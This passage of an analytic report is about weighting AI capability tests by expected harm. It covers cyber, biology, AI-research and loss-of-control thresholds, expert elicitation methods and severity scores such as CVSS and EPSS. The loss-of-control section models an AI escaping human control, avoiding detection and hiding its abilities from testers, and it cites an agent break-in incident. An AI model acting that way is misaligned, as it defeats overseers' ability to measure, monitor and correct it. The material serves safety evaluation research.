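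The proposed threshold applies to any model that can complete the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network using at most 100 million tokens, the units in which models process text, so it does not depend on these sums. No model released before 2026 had done so. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten, up from three in an earlier evaluation.

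A test of the whole attack needs no weights for the steps, because a model that fails at one step fails the attempt. Weighting the steps equally would have missed the difference between these two models, since both completed about 22 steps on average, although the average for Mythos Preview may come from the earlier evaluation. The main drawback is that the simulation fixes how the attacker gets in, so it does not measure skill at finding another way in. SaferAI's experts thought that AI would help a good deal with that step.

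To keep the decision from depending on one lucky attempt, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, one success in any number of attempts meets this rule. The opposite error, missing a real capability, is also likely, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time. More attempts would make such misses less likely, and requiring the lower end to exceed a threshold higher than zero would stop a single lucky success from being enough.

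### Why the same method stalls for biology

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues set out a similar chain of six stages but could not propose a usable threshold. Successful sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that the base rate is effectively zero. Cyber analysts can correct a bad estimate with breach reports and simulated networks, but biosecurity experts have to judge how an imagined attacker would do at a task nobody has observed, so there may be nothing to check even a careful estimate against.

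The tests are also incomplete. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole chain, has been validated by several organisations and has not yet been mastered by current models. Models now do very well on planning questions, and their scores on laboratory troubleshooting are still rising, but the evidence about complete plans is less clear. In Anthropic's trials, people helped by Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and people helped by Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and were reported without confidence intervals, so the changes could be noise.

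Anterola and colleagues suggest that a future threshold should count gains only on the physical and hands-on stages, which they consider the bottlenecks. The overall chance of success cannot exceed that of the hardest stage, so progress on the informational stages may change it little. This argument is weaker when the harm is very large, because even a small increase in the chance of success can add many expected deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planning stage has a 25% chance of success, the remaining physical stages together have a 1% chance, and a successful attempt would kill a million people. If AI made planning certain to succeed, the chance per attempt would rise from 0.25% to 1%, and expected deaths per attempt would rise from 2,500 to 10,000.

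The physical barriers may not last. Anterola and colleagues point to automated laboratories and AI tools for biological design, which could turn some hands-on problems into informational ones. They also note that some stages have alternative routes, so treating each as a single step understates the attacker's chance of success. A threshold should therefore not ignore the planning stages entirely. Testers could give the planning stages less weight, but should raise it as the physical barriers fall.

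### AI research

For AI research, Anterola and colleagues base their threshold on the rate of progress instead of expected harm. It covers any model that speeds up AI progress to at least five times its trend rate for at least three months. Three months at that rate would produce 15 months of normal progress, putting AI a year ahead of its trend.

The proposed threshold measures only the speed-up, not which skills arrive early. A fivefold speed-up in translation and video generation would count as much as one in hacking and biological design if both moved the benchmark equally. This is defensible as long as progress is broad, because a general speed-up would bring forward the dangerous skills along with the rest.

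### Loss of control

Loss of control is the hardest case for this method. Murray and colleagues think it should be possible to model, because there is still an actor, a sequence of steps and a harm to measure. But they acknowledge that there is no baseline without AI to subtract, since the AI system is the actor. There are also no crime statistics on the number of attempts. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a real example, but one incident is little evidence of how often such attempts will happen or how they would escalate.

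One way to estimate attempts is to multiply how often people use a system by how often it tries something harmful. If a system ran a million long tasks a year (an invented figure) and tried to escape human control in one out of 100,000, there would be ten attempts a year. Doubling its tendency to try would double the weight on every skill in the escape pathway but leave their relative weights unchanged. This no longer holds if the system tries only when it expects to succeed. If doubling its chance of success also doubled the number of attempts, expected harm would be four times as high. The number of human attackers can also rise with their chance of success, a link that SaferAI's models leave out.

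Errors in testing also compound. A model that hides its abilities, or that testers have not prompted well, could look weaker than it is on every step. If its true chance on each of three steps were 25% higher than its measured chance, its chance of completing all three would be almost twice the estimate. Murray and colleagues expect that uncertainty about this problem would outweigh every other quantity in their models if they included it.

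The list of routes is probably incomplete too. If a system has 20 independent ways to escape, each with a 1% chance of working, its overall chance of escape is about 18%, but an analyst who thought of only five would estimate 5%. This mistake affects some weights less than others. If every route requires the system to avoid detection, a 10% proportional gain in that skill raises the overall chance by 10%, however many routes the analyst missed. The same gain on one of the 20 routes raises it by only about half a percent. Testers can therefore justify a high weight for skills that nearly every route would need, even if they cannot list all the routes.

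## Can expert judgement supply the numbers?

Pathway calculations need numbers that nobody has measured. Analysts usually get them through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for asking experts for numerical estimates. In other fields, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of power plants, and experts set the weights in scores that rank influenza viruses by pandemic risk.

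On AI risk, experts have agreed fairly well on an attacker's chance of success, but much less on how many attackers there would be and how much damage they would do. Hardly anyone has asked them to weight capabilities directly.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

In a Delphi study, each expert answers the same questions alone and gives reasons. The organisers then show the panel the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and the experts can revise their answers. The study runs for two or more rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for the panel to defer to its most senior member, and the reasons can show that two experts differ only because they read a question differently.

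The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi procedure for experts working remotely, named after its four steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the evidence and makes a first estimate alone.
2. Discuss: the experts see one another's estimates and talk them through with a facilitator.
3. Estimate: each expert makes a final estimate alone.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the final estimates mathematically.

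Experts use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and they do not have to agree. For each quantity, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. This is supposed to produce fewer errors than asking everyone for a 90% range, for example.

Neither procedure requires the organisers to check whether an expert estimates well, but the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that does. The organisers add test questions whose answers they know and the experts don't. For each question, the expert gives three values: a low one that, in their judgement, the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If an expert is well calibrated, then over 20 test questions about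 one true answer should fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much through bad luck:

Calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

N is the number of test questions, sᵢ is the share of answers that fell in each range, and pᵢ is the share that should have fallen there (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). The χ² distribution has three degrees of freedom. In an invented example with 20 questions, the numbers of answers in the four ranges are 4, 6, 6 and 4 for expert A and 2, 9, 8 and 1 for expert B. Expert A scores about 0.006 and expert B about 0.83.

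Each calibration score is then multiplied by an information score, which is higher for a narrower range, so that nobody earns much weight by giving very wide ranges. Even if A's information score were twice B's, B would get about 99% of the weight.

### Combining the answers

If one expert puts the chance that an attack succeeds at 1% and another at 30%, the plain average is 15.5%. A common alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The experts' odds are 0.01/0.99 and 0.30/0.70, or about 0.010 and 0.43. The square root of their product is about 0.066, which corresponds to a probability of about 6%.

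Both rules have a reasonable justification. The plain average is right if one of the experts is correct and we have no idea which. The geometric rule handles new evidence consistently, so if a report doubled both experts' odds, the analyst would get the same answer by pooling the estimates before or after the update. With the plain average, updating first gives 24% and pooling first gives 27%. However, the geometric rule gives a pooled chance of zero if a single expert says zero, whatever the others say.

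The choice of averaging rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two experts estimate the chance that an attack on a bank succeeds at 1% and 30%, and both estimate 10% for an attack on a water company. The bank attack is then more likely to succeed under the plain average (15.5% against 10%) but less likely under the geometric rule (6% against 10%).

The choice of pooling method matters even more for quantities without an upper limit. If eight experts estimate $1 billion in damage and a ninth estimates $100 billion (invented figures), the plain average is $12 billion, the geometric mean is about $1.7 billion and the median is $1 billion. The plain average is the natural choice for expected harm, since a one-in-nine chance of losing $100 billion should count for a lot. But it makes the result depend mostly on one person, so analysts should report how much the weights change under the other two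 methods.

### From Cybench scores to an attacker's chances

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, held a two-hour online workshop that followed the IDEA steps. The aim was to translate results on Cybench, the hacking puzzles that SaferAI later used in its risk models, into a chance of success in a real attack. In their scenario, a cybercrime group uses targeted phishing emails to get into a large American company, installs malware and then steals data or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the chance that the group succeeds in creating and deploying the malware. They started from a 25% chance without AI, which came from professional forecasters in another study.

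The organisers chose five puzzles, from one that the fastest human team had solved in seven minutes to one that had taken five and a half hours. For each, the experts had to assume that it was the hardest puzzle the group's AI model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half minutes to revise.

Of the twenty people invited, eleven accepted and seven estimated every step of the exercise, but the organisers excluded two of them for misreading the question. The published estimates cover all five puzzles for five people, three in Group A and two in Group B. These are the averages of their final estimates:

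| Fastest human time for the hardest puzzle solved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that the puzzles were isolated problems, whereas real malware development is messy, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Group A's estimates imply that the best model adds 47 percentage points to the chance of success, while Group B's imply 13. If the number of attempts and the damage were the same, Group A's estimates would give this skill about 3.6 times as much weight.

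Geometric pooling would not help here. For the hardest puzzle, it gives 59%, nearly the same as the plain average of 58%, because none of the estimates is close to zero. The median is 70%, but only because Group A had more members. A third estimate of 38% from Group B would have lowered the median to 54%.

The organisers had grouped people by employer, not by opinion, so the discussions may have pushed the groups apart. By the second puzzle, though, the private first estimates already averaged 44% in Group A and 29% in Group B. Discussion also seems to have cleared up at least one misunderstanding, after which a member of Group B cut an estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30%. Participants also asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle reliably or only once, but these questions stayed open.

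### Agreement on chances, disagreement on quantities

For SaferAI's later cyber risk models, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts made two rounds of estimates for ransomware attacks on smaller firms. Between the rounds, they discussed their answers in a workshop led by superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The full exercise would have required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, one for each of ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, and would have taken weeks or months.

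The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about probabilities of success. Only the disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because a probability cannot exceed 100% but the number of attackers has no such limit.

This pattern affects some weights more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one expert expects 50 attacks a year costing $2 million each and another expects 500 costing $10 million each. Their estimates of expected harm differ by a factor of 50 even if they agree on every chance of success. But attempts and damage multiply the weight on every step of an attack equally, so the two experts would still agree on how the steps compare. They might disagree widely about how much hacking should count compared with biology. Expert panels can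 therefore weight the steps within a pathway more reliably than they can weight one pathway against another, as long as better skills do not also attract more attackers.

Murray and colleagues found other signs of weak estimates. One expert apparently ignored the baseline without AI and gave a value a third as large, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The researchers also checked whether experts far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as people who know they are in the minority might. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. They measure how experts respond to disagreement but not how accurate they are, since the whole group could be wrong.

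### Simulated experts

Murray and colleagues compared these answers with those of their simulated panel, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. On chances of success, the simulated panel was within 6% of the human experts on average and always within 15%. On quantities, its estimates were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's, and nobody knows which panel was more accurate.

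The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but they were five versions of one model, so their opinions were not independent. Sometimes they expected less uplift from a model that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt explained that such a model could also solve all the easier ones. Taken literally, these estimates would give a skill a negative risk weight over part of its range.

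*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tested simulated panels against known results from three cybersecurity benchmarks. The panels' estimates had correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with the real results and improved as the panels received more evidence. This is encouraging, but even a panel whose every estimate was half the true value would still have a perfect correlation. Benchmark results are also easier to check than the number of crimes a model will cause. Simulated panels look most useful for drafting large numbers of probability estimates for human experts to review.

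### What 272 experts ranked

The largest recent study ranked risks, which is not the same as weighting capabilities. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts between September and November 2025, and 214 finished all three rounds. The study covered 24 risk domains, including fraud, environmental harm and AI-enabled weapons. Experts rated severity only in domains they said they knew about, so each domain had between 34 and 163 raters.

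For each domain, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. Assuming organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave catastrophic harm an average probability of at least 10% in 18 of the 24 domains. Assuming pragmatic, cost-effective safety measures, the average was above 10% in five domains and at least 5% in all 24.

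The 10% figure is easy to overinterpret because it is an average of the panel's beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues caution that these averages are not calibrated frequencies. An average of 10% could mean that everyone said 10%, or that a fifth of the panel said 50% and the rest said zero. A loss of $100 billion also counts as a catastrophe on this scale, even if nobody dies, and the estimate of cybercrime that Anterola and colleagues start from is already $500 billion a year.

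The domain figures also can't be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe. With 18 risks at 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they all came from a single event. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this overall chance, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. They also did not ask how likely the same harms would be without AI, so the figures don't measure uplift.

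The main limitation for weighting tests is that the experts rated "dangerous capabilities" as a single domain, which covers almost everything on the list that Shevlane and colleagues drew up, including hacking and persuasion. The experts gave this domain a 21.5% probability of catastrophe, the highest of the five they rated most severe, but testers can't use this figure to decide whether hacking should count for more than persuasion.

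Even a finer ranking of domains by danger would not provide weights, because a domain can be very dangerous without getting much worse as models improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better AI skills would raise the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 20.1% in one domain and from 1% to 3% in another. The first domain would rank far higher on danger, but if the catastrophes were equally bad, the skills behind the second would get 20 times as much weight, because they would add 2 percentage points of risk instead of 0.1.

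The ranking also depends on the scale. Three domains tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5, but their probabilities of catastrophe were 21.5%, 21.0% and 16.6%. Averaging scores on a five-point scale gives the step from severe to catastrophic the same weight as the step from negligible to minor, although the first may involve thousands of times more deaths.

### Forecasts that depend on a capability

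Forecasting studies of particular threats come closer to supplying risk weights, because in some of them forecasters estimate how much a risk would change if models gained a stated ability. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the participants estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

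The median expert put this risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if language models had several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a virology troubleshooting test. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the difference is 1,200 expected deaths a year, and more if the epidemic is larger.

This is almost a risk weight. But a model that could match top virologists would probably also be better at planning and at explaining procedures, and experts imagining such a model may have included the effects of those skills. The estimate also doesn't show how the rise would be divided among the capabilities in the question.

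*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a narrower exercise, on programs that spread themselves between computers. With the AI capability in question, the experts' median estimate of total annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small and the underlying evidence fragmentary. The reported range is also wide, since a fivefold rise adds four times as much damage as a twofold rise from the same starting point.

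### Asking for weights directly

To produce risk weights, the organisers would ask experts how the risk changes when one test score changes and everything else stays fixed. They might ask, "Take a model with these test scores, these safeguards and this many users. What is the annual chance that it contributes to an event killing more than 100,000 people? What would the chance be if its score on this one test rose by 20 points and nothing else changed?" They would repeat the question for each skill, using the same measure of harm.

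In an invented example, an expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.30%. The expert thinks a 20-point gain in laboratory troubleshooting would raise it to 0.36%, and the same gain in persuasion instead would raise it to 0.32%. Troubleshooting adds three times as much risk, so if these were the only two skills, their weights would be 75% and 25%.

The organisers should also ask the expert for an estimate in which both scores rise. If the answer were 0.42%, the two gains together would add 0.12 percentage points. The separate gains sum to only 0.08, so a weighted sum would leave out the other 0.04. Ten skills make 45 pairs, which is too many for most panels, so the organisers could ask only about pairs of skills on the same pathway.

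Few people can reliably tell a risk of 0.30% from one of 0.32%. Experts may find it easier to judge which of two capability improvements would add more risk, and by what factor. These ratios can also be checked for consistency. An expert who thinks that hacking should count three times as much as persuasion, and persuasion twice as much as earning money, should give hacking six times the weight of earning money. If the expert instead says two, at least one of the three ratios must be wrong.

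### What test questions and published reasons can repair

Nobody has a track record of forecasting engineered pandemics or AI takeovers, and nobody will have one soon. Twenty years without an epidemic like the one in the biology study would do little to show whether the annual risk was 0.3% or 1.5%. The chance of seeing none in that time would be 94% at the lower risk and 74% at the higher.

Researchers can at least test experts' judgement on related questions, such as next year's ransomware incidents or the results of an unpublished uplift trial. SaferAI gave its nine experts equal weight, whereas Cooke's method would give more weight to those who did well on such questions. Skill at ordinary cyber questions may not carry over to unprecedented attacks, but there is less reason to trust an expert's judgement about those attacks if they do badly on the ordinary questions.

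Test questions can't correct for people who never joined the panel. Saeri and colleagues could track 826 invitations, and 163 of the people invited (20%) completed the survey. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried about AI than other experts. If half of all experts would say 5%, half would say 25%, and the worried half were three times as likely to reply, the survey average would be 20% instead of 15%. This bias matters less for weights than for overall risk, because the relative weights would stay the same if worried experts doubled every estimate. It matters a good deal if they are especially worried about particular risks, as specialists in one field might be.

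Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen, is easier to measure. Everyone in the Cybench workshop started from 25% and saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some participants said this made them inclined to raise their estimate with each puzzle. Organisers could shuffle the tasks, or give half the panel a different starting figure, and see how much the estimates change.

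Experts have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and AI experts thought it unlikely that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Questions that begin "suppose a model could do this" reduce the problem, because experts don't have to predict when a model will gain the ability. But an expert who expects the ability to be decades away may picture today's model with one extra skill, rather than the far more capable system that would probably have it.

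Published reasons help most when they show what evidence would settle a disagreement. The workshop's two groups disagreed about whether a model's skill at hacking puzzles helps criminals with limited ability, and recruiting more experts or writing more puzzles would not resolve this. Researchers could test it by giving people of similar ability a capable model in a closed test network and counting how often they produce working malware. A success rate near 38% would support Group B's weight, and one near 72% would support Group A's.

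## What do severity scores in other fields teach?

Software security teams, engineers and public health agencies have long used severity scores to decide which hazards get attention first. These scores combine expert ratings by a fixed rule to rank hazards by how bad they are. A risk-weighted capability score would do the same for AI systems, so it could have the same faults.

### Scoring software flaws

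Organisations learn of far more security flaws in their software than they can fix. Researchers and vendors published about 29,000 new flaws in 2024. To decide what to fix first, most organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw from 0 to 10. A US government advisory council commissioned it in 2003, and FIRST, a non-profit association of security teams, has maintained it since 2005.

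Version 3.1, released in 2019, is still the most widely used. Its base score adds a number for how easy a flaw is to exploit to a number for the damage. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, sets out the formula. For a flaw whose damage stays within the software's own security boundary, it is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

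Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Base score = Exploitability + Impact, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. An analyst chooses a description for each input, and the standard converts it to a number. Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw over the internet (0.85), easily (0.77), without an account (0.85) and without tricking anyone into clicking (0.85). Exploitability is then 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. If the attacker gains total control, C, I and A are each 0.56, so the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8, a "Critical" score.

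| Flaw | Exploitability | Impact | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote, easy, no account or click needed, total control | 3.89 | 5.87 | 9.8 |
| The same, but a user must click | 2.84 | 5.87 | 8.8 |
| The same as the 9.8 flaw, but the attacker can only read data | 3.89 | 3.60 | 7.5 |
| Needs physical access, preparation, administrator rights and a click; total control | 0.12 | 5.87 | 6.0 |

The bottom row shows a weakness of adding the two parts. The flaw there is about one thirty-second as exploitable as the 9.8 flaw, but its score is only 3.8 points lower. Expected harm is the chance of success multiplied by the damage, so if exploitability were proportional to that chance, expected harm would also be about one thirty-second as large. Because the formula adds the parts, a very damaging flaw stays near the middle of the scale however hard it is to use.

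### Where the CVSS weights came from

*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) describes how FIRST's volunteer committee set the numbers. The committee sorted real flaws into five severity levels, and mathematicians under contract then looked for an equation that would score each flaw within the range for its level. No equation fitted perfectly, so the committee accepted errors of up to 0.5 points. The specification does not explain the constants, or why the version for flaws that cross a security boundary has a term raised to the 15th power.

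Mell and colleagues then tested the equation against the committee's opinions. Twelve members compared 66 types of flaw, which cover 90% of the flaws in the national database. The researchers used a voting rule to merge the answers into one ranking, then looked for the scores closest to CVSS's own that fully agreed with it. Those scores differed from CVSS's by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The researchers conclude that security teams can use the equation without understanding how it works. This is evidence that the equation reproduces its maintainers' judgement, but not that the judgement is right.

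Other people do not apply the standard consistently either. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they disagreed about very common types of flaw. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% of those 59 changed the severity level of at least one. Inconsistency seemed to depend more on ambiguous definitions than on the raters' experience. Of all the users surveyed, 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

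The most damaging criticism is that too many organisations treat the CVSS base score as a measure of their own risk. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute made this argument, according to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*. The base score leaves out whether anyone is attacking the flaw and what the affected machine does, so a flaw gets the same base score on a spare laptop and on a computer that controls a hospital's ventilators.

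### What version 4.0 changed

Version 4.0, released in 2023, replaced the equation with a ranking built from expert comparisons. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the new inputs can combine in about 15 million ways, too many for volunteers to rank. The committee grouped the combinations into 270 sets and asked experts to compare pairs of sets and pick the more severe one. It turned the answers into points with the Elo system, which rates chess players from their wins and losses. On the usual chess scale, experts would pick a set with a 100-point lead over another in about 64% of comparisons between the two.

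The committee also had to decide where "Critical" ends and "High" begins. It wanted the new labels to match the old ones, so it asked its members, who numbered more than 30, to mark the boundaries in the ranking. Five did, and the committee averaged their answers. The cutoffs therefore depended on five people, although the ranking drew on many comparisons. Organisations often act on the label rather than the decimal score.

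FIRST also renamed the scores to discourage misuse. A score based only on the flaw itself is now called CVSS-B. If analysts add information about current threats and their own network, it becomes CVSS-BTE, which FIRST considers much closer to a measure of risk. If they leave that information out, the calculation uses worst-case values instead.

### Predicting attacks from data

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates only the probability that someone will exploit a flaw. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues introduced it in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) as a forecast for the year after a flaw becomes public. The first model used only 16 inputs so that it could run in a spreadsheet. Later versions use machine learning and forecast the next 30 days, because most organisations decide what to fix about a month at a time.

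The data come from sensor networks that record attempted attacks. For the third version of EPSS, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, used 6.4 million records, each showing that a flaw was exploited on a particular day. Only 12,243 of 192,035 published flaws, or 6.4%, had been exploited in six and a half years. An organisation that patches by CVSS score alone will therefore spend much of its time on flaws that nobody attacks. Jacobs and colleagues estimate that patching critical flaws using EPSS can take one eighth of the effort of a comparable CVSS strategy.

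*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) is less favorable to EPSS. Of 1,226 flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, only 19.9% ever had an EPSS score of 0.5 or more before joining the list, and 22.4% had no score.

The missing scores are a real gap, but the 0.5 threshold is too high. If a flaw has a steady 10% chance of being exploited in any 30 days, its chance over a year is 1 − 0.9^(365/30), or about 72%, even though its score never rises above 0.1. Koscinski and colleagues also checked only flaws that attackers exploited. To judge whether the probabilities are accurate, they would have needed to include unexploited flaws and check, for example, whether attackers exploit about a tenth of the flaws with a score of 0.1 within 30 days.

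They also compared four scoring systems on 600 Microsoft flaws, and only five flaws were in all four top-100 lists. Four unrelated lists would share about 0.5 flaws on average, so the systems agree slightly, but not enough for an organisation to treat them as interchangeable. CVSS produced so many ties that its "top 20" contained 198 flaws.

One of the four systems, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), uses a decision tree instead of adding or multiplying scores. An analyst answers a few questions, such as whether attackers are already using a software flaw and how much harm it could do to the public, and the answers lead to one of four actions, from "Track" to "Act". This makes the value judgements easier to see, so anyone who disagrees can point to the branch they would change.

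Disagreement also matters when an attack passes through several machines. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) applied four scoring systems to a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power grid network that hackers attacked in 2015 and found that the systems disagreed substantially. Flaws in substation equipment had very low EPSS scores, which Hellsten and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of profiting from attacks on it. A model that learns from the most common attacks will give little weight to rare sabotage, which is closer to what a catastrophe-weighted test has to measure.

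Hellsten and colleagues suggest a composite score, whereas Koscinski and colleagues warn that combining scores may only amplify the noise. Whether combining helps depends on what the scores measure. Multiplying a probability of attack by an estimate of damage makes sense because both are factors in expected harm. Averaging two ratings of general urgency that were built in different ways gives a number that is hard to interpret.

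### Multiplying ranks

Engineers face a similar problem in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military developed in the 1940s and the car industry later adopted. A team lists the ways a product could fail and rates each from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect before it causes harm. Traditionally, the team multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. Multiplying treats a doubling of any rating as equally important, although nobody chooses weights explicitly.

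A failure rated (10, 1, 5) and one rated (5, 5, 2) both score 50 when the ratings are multiplied. The first might be a brake failure that kills the driver but almost never happens, and the second a faulty window motor. Multiplying would be reasonable if the ratings were proportional to real quantities, as probabilities are when we multiply them across the steps of an attack. But the ratings are ranks, which show order but not distance, so a severity of 10 does not mean twice as much harm as a severity of 5.

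Suppose, with invented numbers, that the brake failure costs $10 million, occurs in one car in a million and escapes inspection 30% of the time. Its expected cost is $3 per car. Suppose the window failure costs $10,000, occurs in one car in 1,000 and escapes inspection 5% of the time. Its expected cost is $0.50 per car. The two failures have the same priority number, but the brake failure's expected cost is six times as high. If a severity of 10 meant $1 million instead, the brake failure's expected cost would be only $0.30 per car, less than the window failure's, even though the ratings would be the same.

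In 2019, American and German car industry bodies replaced the priority number with a table that assigns each combination of ratings a high, medium or low priority for action. The table puts most emphasis on severity. It still depends on judgement, but it avoids the mistake of multiplying ranks.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, usually with green, yellow and red cells. It avoids arithmetic on ranks, but it can still put hazards in the wrong order. In the best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

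For example, a simple matrix might score likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and split each into low and high at 0.5. A hazard is red if both are high, green if both are low and yellow otherwise. A hazard with likelihood and severity both at 0.6 is red, with an expected harm of 0.36. One with a likelihood of 0.45 and a severity of 0.95 is only yellow, although its expected harm is higher, at 0.43.

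The errors are worst when more severe hazards are less likely. Suppose that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with 0.375 on each is green, with an expected harm of 0.14. One with a likelihood of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 is yellow, but its expected harm is only 0.065. Every green hazard in this example has a higher expected harm than every yellow one, so choosing at random would be better than following the colours. This is a serious problem for AI risk, because small incidents are common and catastrophes are rare.

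### Ranking influenza viruses

The closest precedent for weighting signs of a catastrophe that has not happened comes from public health. After the 2009 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and outside influenza experts developed the Influenza Risk Assessment Tool. It ranks animal influenza viruses by how likely they are to start spreading between people and how serious the effects would be if they did.

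Experts rate each virus from 1 to 10 on ten elements, including human infections so far, transmission between laboratory animals, and the population's existing immunity. The final score for each question is a weighted average of the ten ratings. To set the weights, experts ranked the elements by importance for each question, and a standard formula turned the ranks into numbers:

Weight of the element ranked k = (1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n)

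With ten elements, the top-ranked one gets 29.3% of the weight, the next 19.3%, and the last 1%. The formula averages all the sets of weights consistent with the ranking. This spares experts from saying how much more one element matters than another, but it also means that no expert judged the top element to be 29 times as important as the last.

In 2024, the CDC scored a strain of H5N1 bird flu from a Texas dairy worker at 5.79 for emergence and 6.12 for impact. Human infections have the largest weight in the emergence score, 0.293. If experts had rated that element three points higher, the emergence score would have risen by 0.88 to 6.67. That would have put it above the emergence score of an H7N9 virus from 2017, which scored 6.5 for emergence and 7.5 for impact. The same rise on the element with the smallest weight would have added only 0.03.

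The CDC doesn't claim to predict pandemics, and it sensibly reports the two scores separately. Multiplying them would repeat FMEA's mistake. H7N9's product would be about 1.4 times the Texas strain's, but that wouldn't mean we should expect it to cause 1.4 times as many deaths.

The weights are almost impossible to check when outcomes are rare. There have been only four influenza pandemics since 1918. H7N9 did not cause a pandemic, but that doesn't show its score was too high. China began vaccinating poultry against it in 2017, and human cases fell from more than 700 in one season to a handful in the next.

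The tool also can't score viruses that nobody has found, and the ancestors of the 2009 pandemic virus circulated in pigs undetected for years. Giving the most weight to human infections has a similar drawback, because its score rises only after the virus has begun to infect people. An AI test that gave most weight to past incidents would have the same delay.

### Severity scales for AI

The newest scales for AI repeat some of these faults. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues kept likelihood and severity separate, as a good severity scale should. But it averaged the numbers of its five harm levels, and the highest level has no upper limit.

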